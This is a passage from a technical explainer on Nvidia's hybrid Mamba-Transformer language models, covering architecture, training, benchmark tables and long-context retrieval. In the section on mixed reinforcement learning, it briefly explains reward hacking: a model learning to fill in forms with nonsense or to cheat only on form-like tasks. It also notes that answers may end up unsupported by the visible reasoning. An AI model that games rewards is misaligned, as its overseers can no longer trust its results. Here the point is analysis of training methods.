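3. It shrinks the old state and adds the new content: hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ Bₜ xₜ.
4. It reads from the state: yₜ = Cₜ hₜ.
5. It multiplies the result by a function of z, and the layer combines the output of all its heads.

The factor a is exp(ΔA), where A is a negative number fixed in training, so a always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose A is −1. With a step size Δ of 0.001, the head keeps 99.9% of its state at each token, and 37% of an old entry is left after 1,000 tokens. With a step size of 3, a single token erases 95% of the earlier state. The model computes a new Δ for every token, so it can add little to the state for filler words and much more for a name.

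Information also gets lost because entries overlap. For example, a state with two slots and no decay can store the number 12 for Ann at address (1, 0) and 7 for Bob at (0, 1), and the model can read both back exactly. If the model then stores 5 for Carla at (0.6, 0.8), the state becomes (12 + 3, 7 + 4), or (15, 11), and a lookup for Ann returns 15 instead of 12. A real head has room for 128 addresses that don't interfere with one another, but a long document contains many more facts than that. An attention layer would have kept all three entries separate and compared the question with each.

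*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved that this limit is fundamental, because a model with a fixed-size state can't copy arbitrarily long text, whereas a two-layer Transformer can copy strings of exponential length. This is the reason for keeping a few attention layers. Dao and Gu tried different numbers of them in a 48-layer model with 350M parameters. Perplexity (lower is better) was 8.60 with none, 8.38 with one and 8.26 with six, compared with 8.68 for a standard Transformer.

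### The 2024 comparison

Nvidia tested the idea at a more realistic size before building a product on it. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained 8B models of different designs on the same data, an earlier version of the Nemotron-4 corpus. They trained a Transformer, a pure Mamba model and a pure Mamba-2 model on 1.1 trillion tokens each, then a Transformer, a pure Mamba-2 model and a hybrid on 3.5 trillion each. The hybrid had 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 FFNs. The team chose this share of attention because 130M-parameter models reached their lowest loss when about 8% of layers were attention, a result the team confirmed with 840M models.

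These are the results after 3.5 trillion tokens (in per cent). For the last three rows, the team trained the Transformer and the hybrid further on longer sequences:

| Test | Transformer | Pure Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 12 standard tasks | 53.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |
| MMLU, five examples | 50.1 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 77.6 | 52.1 | 82.0 |
| RULER, 16,000 tokens | 62.3 | – | 74.2 |
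| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 56.5 | – | 69.9 |
| HotpotQA among unrelated documents, 32,000-token models | 48.2 | – | 41.9 |

The pure Mamba-2 model had knowledge from training but couldn't reliably look up information in its prompt. Given a phone book and asked for one person's number, it failed once the book was longer than about 1,000 tokens. After the shorter training run, the pure models' wrong answers typically shared several digits with the right one, as would happen if entries overlapped in the models' memory. The hybrid made no errors on phone books of up to 5,500 tokens, beyond the 4,096 it was trained on, and a version trained on longer text handled phone books of more than 150,000 tokens.

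After 1.1 trillion tokens of training, Mamba-2 trailed the Transformer by 17 points on MMLU, mostly because of the question format. The gap shrank to one point when the prompt left out the answer choices and the test scored the text of each possible answer instead of the letters A to D. More training also closed most of the gap on the standard format.

The hybrid's lead on RULER at 32,000 tokens looks inflated, because almost half of it comes from one of the 13 tasks, on which the Transformer scored 0.35% because it kept copying the answer to the worked example. The hybrid was weaker than the Transformer on questions that combine facts from several documents, scoring about 6 points lower on two such tests and 3 lower on another. Waleffe and colleagues suspected that irrelevant documents confuse the Mamba layers because the question comes only at the end. They also suspected that training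 on long sequences made by joining unrelated texts had contributed to the problem.

### Nemotron-H

Nemotron-H, from spring 2025, follows the same plan. The 8B model has 52 layers (4 attention, 24 Mamba-2 and 24 FFN), and the 56B model has 118 (10 attention, 54 Mamba-2 and 54 FFN). Neither uses position embeddings, which usually tell a Transformer where each token is, because Mamba layers already process tokens in order. Nvidia trained the 8B model on 15 trillion tokens and the 56B model on 20 trillion, using 6,144 H100s for the 56B model.

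The fairest test of the design is the comparison with Nemotron-T-8B, which was trained on the same data. The hybrid scored higher on 8 of 15 tests (Nvidia reports 7 in the text, but its published scores show 8). It scored more than a point lower on four, two in maths and two in code. The two models' averages are 64.0% and 63.7%, so replacing 28 of the 32 attention layers made almost no difference to the average on these mostly short tests.

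Nvidia also made a 47B version of the large model with a method called MiniPuzzle, which combines Minitron's pruning scores with a Puzzle-style search under a memory limit. The aim was to run it in four-bit precision on an RTX 5090, a consumer card with 32 GiB of memory (a GiB is about 7% more than a gigabyte). The 56B parameters alone would have taken up 29.5 GiB. The search removed half of the attention layers, leaving five, and distillation on 63 billion tokens repaired the rest. Base models compare as follows (in per cent):

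| Test | Nemotron-H 56B | Nemotron-H 47B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 60.5 | 61.8 | 58.8 | 51.3 |
| MMLU | 84.2 | 83.6 | 86.1 | 78.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.7 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 83.9 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 59.4 | 57.4 | 64.6 | 42.9 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 60.4 | 61.0 | 56.7 | 57.3 |

The 56B model beat Llama on 16 of 17 tests and was roughly level with Qwen. It generated 2.4 times as many tokens per second per H100 as either rival, and the 47B version generated 2.9 times as many. The 8B model was 1.8 times as fast as Qwen2.5 7B and 3 times as fast as Llama 3.1 8B. All these speed comparisons are for 65,536 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens, a workload that suits hybrids very well. The 56B model also has fewer parameters than its rivals, which accounts for some of its speed advantage. But Nvidia ran its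 models on an early implementation and the rivals on mature software, so the hybrids could probably have run faster.

### Pretraining in eight bits

The 56B model was also the first Nemotron that Nvidia pretrained entirely with an eight-bit recipe (FP8). Eight-bit numbers need half the memory traffic of 16-bit ones, and the H100 multiplies them faster. But eight bits allow only 256 values, so the software multiplies each block of numbers by a scale factor before rounding. This factor is the largest value the format can hold divided by the largest value in the block.

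The eight-bit format Nvidia used for parameters and activations has a maximum value of 448. If the largest number in a block is 0.5, every number in the block is multiplied by a scale of 896. A value of 0.1 becomes 89.6, which rounds to 88, and dividing by 896 gives 0.098. Anything in this block smaller than about a millionth becomes zero. Gradients vary more in size, so they use a second eight-bit format with a wider range and coarser steps. Nvidia kept the first four and last four linear layers in 16 bits because training was less stable otherwise.

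To check the method, Nvidia trained two 8B Transformers on 15 trillion tokens, one in eight-bit precision and one in 16-bit. The eight-bit model did as well or better on benchmarks. In such experiments the eight-bit loss was usually less than 0.1% higher, and the gap widened towards the end, perhaps because tiny updates were rounded to zero. Experiments with models smaller than 8B had given misleading results, so the 8B results may not hold at 56B either, and Nvidia reports no 16-bit version of the 56B model for comparison.

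### Nemotron Nano 2

Nemotron Nano 2, released in August 2025, is a hybrid reasoning model designed for modest hardware. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), Nvidia first pretrained a 12B model on 20 trillion tokens, again in 8-bit precision but with separate scaling factors for small blocks of each matrix. Six of that model's 62 layers are attention layers.

Nvidia trained the model on another 18.9 billion tokens to prepare it for long texts. The target context length was 128,000 tokens, but Nvidia used sequences of 512,000 because shorter sequences split more documents. In a trial on Nemotron-H-8B, the longer sequences raised the RULER score at 128,000 tokens from 73.7% to 81.0%.

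The target hardware was a single A10G, a data-centre card with 22 GiB of usable memory. The 12B parameters alone exceed that, at 22.9 GiB in 16-bit precision. Nvidia set aside 5% of the memory for software and 1.3 GiB for a possible image reader, which left 19.66 GiB. Pruning and distillation reduced the model to 8.9 billion parameters, or 16.6 GiB. At 128,000 tokens, each attention layer's cache takes up half a GiB. Nvidia cut the attention layers from six to four, so the cache needs 2 GiB and the total is about 18.6 GiB. With 32 attention layers, the cache alone would need 16 GiB.

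Removing Mamba heads hurt reasoning more than removing other parts of the model. A candidate that lost an eighth of them scored 59.1% on reasoning tests, while one of almost the same size that kept them all scored 63.0%. The compressed 9B base model still did worse than the 12B base. It scored 74.5% on MMLU, down from 78.2%, and with 32 attempts per question it solved 9 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, down from 17.

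### Post-training in stages

Nvidia taught the 12B model to reason before compressing it, and much of the work consisted of repairing what the previous stage had damaged:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on about 80 billion tokens, mostly answers with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. About a tenth of the prompts also appeared with the reasoning removed, for the reasoning switch. Nvidia joined examples into sequences of 128,000 tokens, which probably explains why function calling got worse.
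2. A second round on function calling, with the examples kept separate.
3. A third round on long texts and on reasoning cut short.
4. Separate branches of further training: reinforcement learning on instructions that a program could check, DPO on successful and failed function calls, and reinforcement learning with a reward model for chat.
5. A blend of the best reasoning version and the best chat version, with roughly equal weight for each.

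The 9B model then went through its own distillation, DPO and reinforcement learning. Training on instructions lowered its MMLU-Pro score, and a short extra round of distillation restored it. Chat training caused new drops in performance, which another blend reversed.

The finished 12B model compares with Alibaba's Qwen3 as follows (in per cent, reasoning on):

| Test | Nano 2 12B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
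| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 76.3 | 69.3 | 66.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 64.5 | 59.6 | 64.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 70.8 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 18.8 | 24.7 | 26.0 |
| Arena Hard (chat) | 74.0 | 78.4 | 87.7 |
| RULER, 128,000 tokens | 83.4 | 74.1 | 73.6 |

Nvidia advertised the 9B version as matching or beating Qwen3-8B on reasoning tests at up to six times the throughput. The accuracy claim holds for the tests Nvidia chose to highlight, but even the 12B model was behind in chat and scientific programming.

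On one A10G GPU in 16-bit precision, Nano 2 generated three to six times as many tokens per second as Qwen3-8B, with a peak of 6.3 times, on workloads such as 1,000 tokens in and 8,000 out, or 8,000 in and 16,000 out. Much of this gain is due to the card's limited memory. An 8B Transformer with Nemotron-T's dimensions would leave room for about two conversations of 24,000 tokens, while Nano 2 leaves room for about ten. A sixfold gain is unlikely when most answers are short.

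### A cap on reasoning

With the Llama Nemotron models, developers could only turn reasoning on or off. With Nano 2, they can also limit how many tokens the model uses for reasoning. The software counts tokens from the start of the reasoning. When the count reaches the limit, the software waits for the next line break, so that the model can finish its sentence, and then inserts the marker that ends the reasoning. If no line break comes within 500 tokens, it inserts the marker anyway. A limit of 2,000 tokens can therefore allow up to 2,500 tokens of reasoning, plus the answer.

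At first, when its reasoning was interrupted, the model often went on reasoning in the answer, which used up the tokens the cap was meant to save. With small budgets it also tended to write the end marker a second time, as if it were still reasoning. Nvidia fixed both problems by cutting the reasoning in about 5% of the post-training data to 1,000–2,000 tokens while keeping the final answers. Because those answers came from the complete reasoning, this probably had the drawback of also teaching the model to give confident answers that its visible reasoning doesn't support.

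### Looking things up in a long text

The main objection to hybrids is that a few attention layers may not be enough to find a detail far back in a long text. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off attention in three hybrids from other companies, and retrieval fell to 0%. With just 15% of the attention heads active, it was nearly perfect. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a model needs attention to recall its input beyond a few hundred tokens.

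The Mamba layers also contribute to retrieval, however, by working out what the attention layers should look for. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave hybrids a short list of pairs such as "mango = wood" and asked for one of the values. Removing the earliest Mamba-type layer cut accuracy to 5% or less, even with all the attention layers intact. When they copied the output of one later block from a prompt about one word into a prompt about another, Qwen3.5-9B answered the first prompt's question in at least 97% of cases.

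That may also be why Mamba fails on its own. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave Nvidia's pure Mamba-2 8B the name before the phone book, so that it had to store only one entry, but it still did badly on long books. Putting a flag next to the right entry more than doubled its accuracy, and raising Δ for the ten or so tokens of the phone number made its accuracy almost perfect. The state had enough room, but the model identified the important entry several layers too late to store it properly.

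Research is less settled on how much attention a hybrid needs. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) found that recall improves with more attention and mostly reaches the Transformer's level at one attention layer for every three linear ones. Nemotron-H-8B has one for every six. But *Every Attention Matters* (2025) chose one for every four or seven and describes hybrids as better than Transformers at retrieval. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) also reports strong retrieval with one in six, on contexts up to about 1.5 times the training length.

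Nvidia's own results don't show a general loss. At 131,072 tokens, the instruction-tuned Nemotron-H-8B scored 81.7% on RULER, between Qwen2.5 7B at 84.4% and Llama 3.1 8B at 77.7%. These models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Nvidia also trained a Transformer and a hybrid in the same way and found similar RULER scores at that length, but didn't publish the numbers. RULER consists largely of artificial searches for planted facts. Nvidia published no matched test of Nemotron-H or Nano 2 on the harder task of combining several documents, where Waleffe and colleagues found their hybrid weaker.

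Reasoning training can also weaken a hybrid's recall over long texts. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this in hybrids that were converted from Transformers and then fine-tuned on worked maths solutions. One model's score for finding a planted fact in 256,000 tokens fell from 67.2% to 9.4%, because such solutions mostly reward attention to nearby steps. In the paper's tests, restoring the old query and key parameters recovered much of the lost recall without further training. Nano 2 seems to have avoided this problem, perhaps because its third stage of fine-tuning included long texts. The 12B model scored 84.7% on RULER at 128,000 tokens before post-training and 83.4% afterwards.

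Nvidia has kept the hybrid design through the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). The next generation after Nano 2 also turned the FFNs into mixtures of experts, and *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* reports that the generation's first model handled a million tokens better than Nano 2's 12B base.

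## Nemotron 3 Nano, the first with a mixture of experts

Nano 2's FFNs use all their parameters on every token, whether it is a comma or the hardest step of a proof. In Nemotron 3 Nano, released on 15 December 2025, Nvidia replaced each FFN with a mixture of experts (MoE), a layer that contains many small networks and runs only a few of them for each token. According to Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the model has 31.6 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the 9B Nano 2, but uses only 3.2 billion of them per token. (Nvidia also gives a figure of 3.6 billion, which includes the table of input tokens.)

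*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) lists the 52 layers as 23 Mamba-2 layers, 23 MoE layers and 6 attention layers. Each attention layer stores two sets of keys and values per token. Nano 2 has only four attention layers, but each stores eight sets. In 16-bit precision, Nano's cache therefore grows by 2 × 6 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 6,144 bytes per token, compared with 16,384 for Nano 2. A million tokens take up about 6 gigabytes in Nano's cache.

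### One token's way through the router

Each MoE layer has 128 experts to choose from and two shared experts that process every token. Each expert is an ordinary FFN with about 10 million parameters. The experts in all layers together hold about 29.8 billion parameters, or 94% of the model.

A small part of the layer called the router chooses the experts. For each token, the layer does the following:

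1. The router multiplies the token's representation (2,688 numbers) by a learned matrix, which gives one score for each of the 128 experts.
2. A sigmoid function turns each score into a gate, a number between 0 and 1.
3. The router adds a small bias to each gate and picks the six experts with the highest totals.
4. These six process the token. The layer adds up their outputs, weighting each by its expert's share of the six gates.
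5. The layer adds the output of the two shared experts.

Suppose the token is "bank" in "She opened an account at the bank". The numbers in this table are invented, and the other 121 experts have lower totals:

| Expert | Score | Gate | Bias | Total | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 | 20.3% |
| 94 | 1.5 | 0.82 | −0.02 | 0.80 | 18.9% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 17.3% |
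| 61 | 0.8 | 0.69 | +0.01 | 0.70 | 15.9% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 | 14.4% |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.57 | +0.02 | 0.59 | 13.2% |
| 45 | 0.4 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.55 | not used |

Expert 45 has a higher gate than expert 8, but its bias keeps it from being chosen. The biases keep the experts about equally busy, a method Nvidia took from DeepSeek. With 6 of 128 experts active, each should receive about 4.7% of tokens. After each training batch, the software subtracts 0.001 from the bias of every expert that received more than its share and adds 0.001 to the bias of those that received less. Without this balancing, experts that happened to be useful early on would receive more tokens and improve further, while the rest would remain untrained. The bias affects only which experts run, so the weights in the last column come from the gates alone.

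Nemotron 3 Nano picks 6 of 128 experts in each layer, which allows about 5.4 billion combinations. According to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, picks 4 of 32. That allows about 36,000 combinations. Having many small experts lets a model combine them more finely for the same amount of computation.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that, in the MoE models it examined, neurons that specialise in a subject such as law or chemistry are spread over many experts, alongside neurons that do something else. Despite their name, the experts are not clearly divided by subject.

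A mixture of experts reduces computation but not memory use. The next token may need any of the experts, so all of them have to stay loaded, and they take up most of the model's 63 gigabytes in 16-bit precision. An ordinary model with 3 billion parameters would do about as much computation per token but need only 6 gigabytes.

### Pretraining on 25 trillion tokens

Nvidia pretrained the model in two phases. The first used 23.5 trillion tokens from a broad mixture of sources, including web pages of medium quality and better, code, maths, academic writing and text in 19 languages besides English. For the last 1.5 trillion tokens, Nvidia switched mainly to its best sources, such as Wikipedia. By then it was also reducing the learning rate, which sets how much each batch changes the parameters, from 0.001 to 0.00001. Nvidia took this ordering of the data from its own earlier research and didn't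 test it again on Nano.

The resulting base model scored higher than Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B base in maths (82.9% against 61.1% on MATH) and Python (78.1% against 70.7% on HumanEval), but slightly lower on MMLU (78.6% against 81.1%). Part of the lead in maths probably comes from the question-and-answer examples that Nvidia included in pretraining, many of them written by Qwen models.

Nvidia checked whether its model had memorised MMLU by having a Qwen model rewrite the questions from a corrected version of the test with new numbers and details. A model that had memorised the answers should do worse on the rewritten questions. A trial version of Nano's base model improved from 78.7% to 83.6%, and Qwen's base model from 82.4% to 83.8%. This suggests that Nano had not memorised the answers, although the rewriting may also have made the questions easier.

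Nvidia made the finished Nano from an earlier base model than the one it released. It found weaknesses in the first base model during development and trained a better one for release, but post-training had already started from the first. The released base model scores 65.1% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 61.4% for the earlier one.

### Extending the context to a million tokens

Nvidia pretrained Nano on sequences of 8,192 tokens, then trained it on another 121 billion tokens with sequences of up to 524,288 tokens. It made this increase in one step, though other developers often lengthen sequences gradually. A fifth of the added text was questions about long documents, 1% was artificial lookup tasks, and the rest came from the second pretraining phase. Training only on long sequences slightly lowered the scores on short tasks. Mixing in sequences of about 4,000 tokens fixed this and also improved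 the long-context scores.

Like Nemotron-H, Nano has no position embeddings, which probably made this easier. Most Transformers use rotary embeddings, which rotate the numbers in each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, so that attention depends on the distance between tokens. If a model has been trained only on distances of up to 512,000 tokens, a text twice as long produces unfamiliar angles. Nano's attention layers compare only content, so they avoid this problem, though they still have to spread attention over twice as many tokens.

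Nvidia measured the result with RULER and has published several sets of scores (in per cent), the first in the white paper *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* and the others in the technical report:

| Model | 128k tokens | 256k | 512k | 1M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, white paper | 74.48 | 71.67 | 66.02 | 54.19 |
| Released base model | 82.92 | 75.44 | – | – |
| Older base model | 86.78 | 79.15 | – | – |
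| Finished model | – | 92.92 | 91.25 | 86.34 |

In the white paper, the base model's score falls by about 3 points the first time the text doubles in length, 6 the second time and 12 the third. The last doubling goes beyond the training length, so some extra loss is unsurprising. At a million tokens the model keeps 73% of its score at 128,000. Its score at a million, 54%, is an average over RULER's 13 tasks. The model may do some of them almost perfectly and fail at others, so the average doesn't show how often it finds a given fact. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the finished model scored 94.8% at a million tokens on a part of RULER that consists only of finding planted facts.

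The white paper and the technical report came out together, yet their scores for the base model at 128,000 tokens differ by more than 8 points. The scores probably come from different versions of the model or different test settings. The downward trend is more reliable than any single score.

Nvidia calls the decline graceful compared with that of Nano 2's 12B base model, whose score fell abruptly between 512,000 and a million tokens. Both models had trained on sequences of up to 512,000 tokens. The older model scored higher at 128,000 tokens, with 85.13%. Nvidia credits the new design with the better result at a million, but the models also differ in size and training data.

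As further evidence, Nvidia measured how well the base model predicted the code in very large software projects. The model's average error over all the tokens up to each point kept falling up to a million tokens. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a running average can keep falling long after the model has stopped improving. If the error is 1.0 for the first 100,000 tokens and 0.5 for all later ones, the running average falls from 0.75 after 200,000 tokens to 0.55 after a million, even though the error on new tokens stays at 0.5.

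Nano did much worse on questions that require reasoning over several long documents. On AA-LCR, a test of this kind by Artificial Analysis, it scored 35.9% and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 59.0%, even though Nano beat Qwen on RULER at every length tested. This fits the weakness that Waleffe and colleagues had found in their hybrid in 2024. Having few attention layers can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-20B, a Transformer, scored only 34.0%.

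Further training can also make Nano worse at retrieving information from long texts. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages built on the released base. Its score for exact retrieval fell from 95.9% at 8,000 tokens to 14.0% at 128,000, while its score for learning from examples in the prompt rose from 59.2% to 81.7%. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) reports that the RULER score of the same project's long-context version fell from 96.6% to 46.9% over a similar range. These results follow changes to the vocabulary and a lot of new training, so they don't describe Nvidia's own model, but developers who adapt Nano have reason to retest it on long texts.

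### Supervised training on longer tasks

Nvidia fine-tuned the older base model on more than 18 million examples, with a new emphasis on agents. For tool use, language models simulated the customer, the assistant and the software it called, and another model discarded conversations in which one of them acted against its goal. Other examples showed larger models fixing bugs in real software projects or working at a command line. Nvidia also removed repetitive reasoning, along with answers in which the teacher models promoted a nation or party. As with Nano 2, Nvidia removed the reasoning from some examples and cut it short in others, so that users can turn off the model's reasoning or limit its length.

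Nano keeps its reasoning from one tool call to the next, so it doesn't have to work out its plan again at each step. When the user sends a new message, the software deletes the earlier reasoning from the prompt to save space.

### Reinforcement learning on everything at once

After fine-tuning, Nvidia used GRPO, the method it had used for Llama Nemotron Ultra, in several environments. An environment is a set of tasks with a way to score the result:

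| Environment | Tasks | What earns the reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition maths | 121,000 | The right final answer |
| Science questions | 135,000 | The right choice among several |
| Programming contests | 22,000 | Code that passes up to 50 tests |
| Detailed instructions | 49,000 | Approval by a program or a language model |
| Structured output | 9,000 | Text in exactly the required format |
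| Questions about five or more documents | 12,000 | Approval by a language model |
| Office work with 26 tools | 690 | The right entries in the databases |
| Bank customer service | about 1,000 | The right entries in the databases |

Nvidia had trained its earlier models in separate stages for different skills, and with Nano 2 each stage tended to damage skills the model had learned in the previous one. For the new model, every batch had 128 prompts, with 16 answers each, and contained tasks from all the environments in fixed proportions. Within each environment, training moved gradually from tasks the model usually solved to tasks it usually failed.

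*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* describes this as more stable than training in stages and "less prone to reward hacking", which means earning the reward without doing the task properly. A plausible reason is that no single skill can drift far when the same batches also test the others. For example, the structured-output environment rewards the right format and ignores the content, so a model trained on it alone could learn to fill in forms with nonsense. In a mixed batch, a general habit of writing nonsense would lose rewards on the other tasks, but the model could still learn to cheat only on tasks that look like forms.

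Nvidia's evidence for the claim is incomplete. The technical report states that training in a single environment often did lasting damage to other skills, and its graphs show that simultaneous training works, with scores on many benchmarks rising together during Nano's training. But neither document directly compares simultaneous training with training in stages, or measures reward hacking. Nvidia has better evidence for two narrower claims. In a direct comparison, ordering tasks from easy to hard gave steadier learning across subjects than random order. Reinforcement learning also matched or beat a version given more supervised training instead, with about five passes through the data rather than three.

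Yang and colleagues, another Nvidia team, got better results from Nano's base model by training it mostly in stages. They trained their model, Nemotron-Cascade 2, first on instructions, then on a mix of tasks, and later on chat, long texts, programming and software repair. It beat Nano on nearly every benchmark, including IFBench, a test of following precise instructions (82.9% against 71.5%), and LiveCodeBench (87.2% against 68.3%). They describe training by subject as very resistant to forgetting, but they also added a distillation stage using earlier versions of the model to recover lost skills.

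This doesn't show that training in stages is better, because their fine-tuning data were also different and apparently much stronger in maths. Before reinforcement learning, their model was already good enough at maths to serve as the maths teacher in the distillation stage. They may also have started from the released base model, which was better. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that simultaneous training is necessary. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports that Nvidia itself later trained more than ten separate specialists as teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

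### Asynchronous training and masked importance sampling

Reinforcement learning uses two programs with copies of the same model, one to generate answers and the other to update the parameters. In synchronous training, the second program waits until the whole batch of answers is ready. One answer may run to 49,000 tokens while the rest finish at 2,000, which leaves many processors idle. Asynchronous training lets both programs keep working, so some answers come from a slightly outdated copy of the model.

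The white paper *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* describes asynchronous training for the whole family, but according to the technical report, Nano's training was synchronous. The white paper may describe the system Nvidia was preparing for the larger models.

Even in synchronous training, the two programs round numbers differently, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token. A mixture of experts makes this worse, because a tiny difference in a gate can send a token to another expert. Nvidia therefore froze the router's parameters during this stage, though it kept adjusting the biases.

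Masked importance sampling corrects for the remaining differences. For each token, the software computes

r = probability in the training program / probability in the generating program.

If the first is 0.24 and the second 0.20, r is 1.2, and the token counts 1.2 times as much in the update. If they are 0.05 and 0.30, r is 0.17. These values differ so much that the token is a poor guide to what the current model would do, so the software ignores it. Nvidia gives no limits for Nano, but Yang and colleagues ignored tokens with r below 0.5 or above 2 in their distillation stage. The technical report includes no run without the correction, so the correction's effect on Nano is unknown.

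### A reward model that reasons first

For chat, where no program can check the answer, Nvidia trained a generative reward model. The older reward models computed a score directly from the text. This one, based on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, reads two answers, writes out their strengths and weaknesses, and then gives each a mark from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Nvidia trained it with reinforcement learning too. Its reward was

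R = −10 × (1 if the format is wrong) − |error in mark 1| − |error in mark 2| − |error in ranking|.

If people gave marks of 4 and 2 and a ranking of 2, and the model predicts 4, 3 and 3, it receives −2.

Nano generated 16 answers to each chat prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so Nvidia arranged the answers in a circle and compared each only with the next, which takes 16. The reward model therefore scored each answer twice, once in first position and once in second, which helps because models that compare answers often favour one position. An answer's reward was the average of its scores from the two comparisons.

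During this training, Nano's reasoning grew longer, even though the reward model was given only the final answers. Nvidia responded by adding a bonus for answers with shorter reasoning than others to the same prompt. Suppose three answers have 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens of reasoning. The software gives them 1, 0.75 and 0 points for brevity, subtracts the average and halves the result, so their rewards change by +0.21, +0.08 and −0.29. A similar rule covers the length of the final answer. The shortest answer gets an extra half point if its quality is in the top fifth. Nvidia found that this reduced wordiness by 30% without lowering accuracy.

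The reward model's scores on two public tests for reward models rose steadily during training. Nvidia also considers generative reward models harder to exploit than ordinary ones, but it bases this on other research and didn't train a second version of Nano with an ordinary reward model for comparison. After the chat stage, Nvidia ran the mixed reinforcement learning once more, so the post-training as a whole still had stages.

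### Accuracy and speed

Nvidia compared the finished model with the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B and with GPT-OSS-20B (in per cent):

| Test | Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 89.1 | 85.0 | 91.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.0 | 73.4 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.3 | 66.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Bench (repairing real software) | 38.8 | 22.0 | 34.0 |
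| Terminal Bench, hard tasks (command line) | 8.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| TauBench V2 (customer service with tools) | 49.0 | 47.7 | 47.5 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 71.5 | 51.0 | 65.0 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (chat) | 67.7 | 57.8 | 48.6 |
| AA-LCR (several long documents) | 35.9 | 59.0 | 34.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (exam questions in many languages) | 59.5 | 77.6 | 69.1 |

In Nvidia's table, Nano is roughly level with both rivals in maths and science, clearly better at following instructions and repairing software, and clearly worse at exam questions in other languages. This contradicts Nvidia's description of Nano as ahead of both in all categories. Nvidia used the rivals' official scores where they existed and otherwise took scores from Artificial Analysis or ran the tests itself, so the test settings may differ between columns.

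Nvidia reports that Nano had 3.3 times the throughput of Qwen3 and 2.2 times that of GPT-OSS on a single H200, with 8,000 input tokens and 16,000 output tokens. Nvidia tried two programs for running models, vLLM and TensorRT-LLM, and used the faster one for each model. Nano and Qwen3 ran with eight-bit parameters and activations, and GPT-OSS with four-bit parameters and 16-bit activations.

The comparison with Qwen3 seems fair for this workload. Both models use a little over 3 billion parameters per token, but Qwen3 has 48 attention layers to Nano's 6, which matters more as the answer gets longer. The GPT-OSS figure depends more on the hardware, because the H200 can't compute directly in four bits and newer Nvidia processors can. The accuracy scores are also for the 16-bit version of Nano, while the speed is for the eight-bit one. The eight-bit version keeps about 99% of the accuracy on a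 typical test, but its score drops from 49.0% to 47.0% on TauBench. Nvidia left the attention layers and the Mamba layers just before them in 16 bits because rounding did the most harm there.

Artificial Analysis largely confirmed the accuracy Nvidia reported. At launch, it placed Nano level with GPT-OSS-20B on its Intelligence Index, as Aigazine reported. Dataconomy's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano 30B A3B (Reasoning)* lists Artificial Analysis's scores for individual tests, which are close to Nvidia's: 75.7% on GPQA, 91% on AIME 2025 and 33.7% on AA-LCR. Small models have improved quickly since then. In August 2026, on a harder version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Nano 15 points and Qwen3.6 35B A3B 32.

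Artificial Analysis also found Nano fast but wordy. eWeek's *Nvidia Nemotron 3 Nano* cites a speed of about 377 tokens per second, ahead of GPT-OSS-20B. But Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano 30B A3B* reports that with reasoning on, users waited a median of 15.2 seconds for the first token of the actual answer, compared with 5.1 seconds for similar open-weight models. For someone waiting for a short reply, the long reasoning can cancel out the speed advantage. The model is cheap, at $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens.

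### Nano Omni

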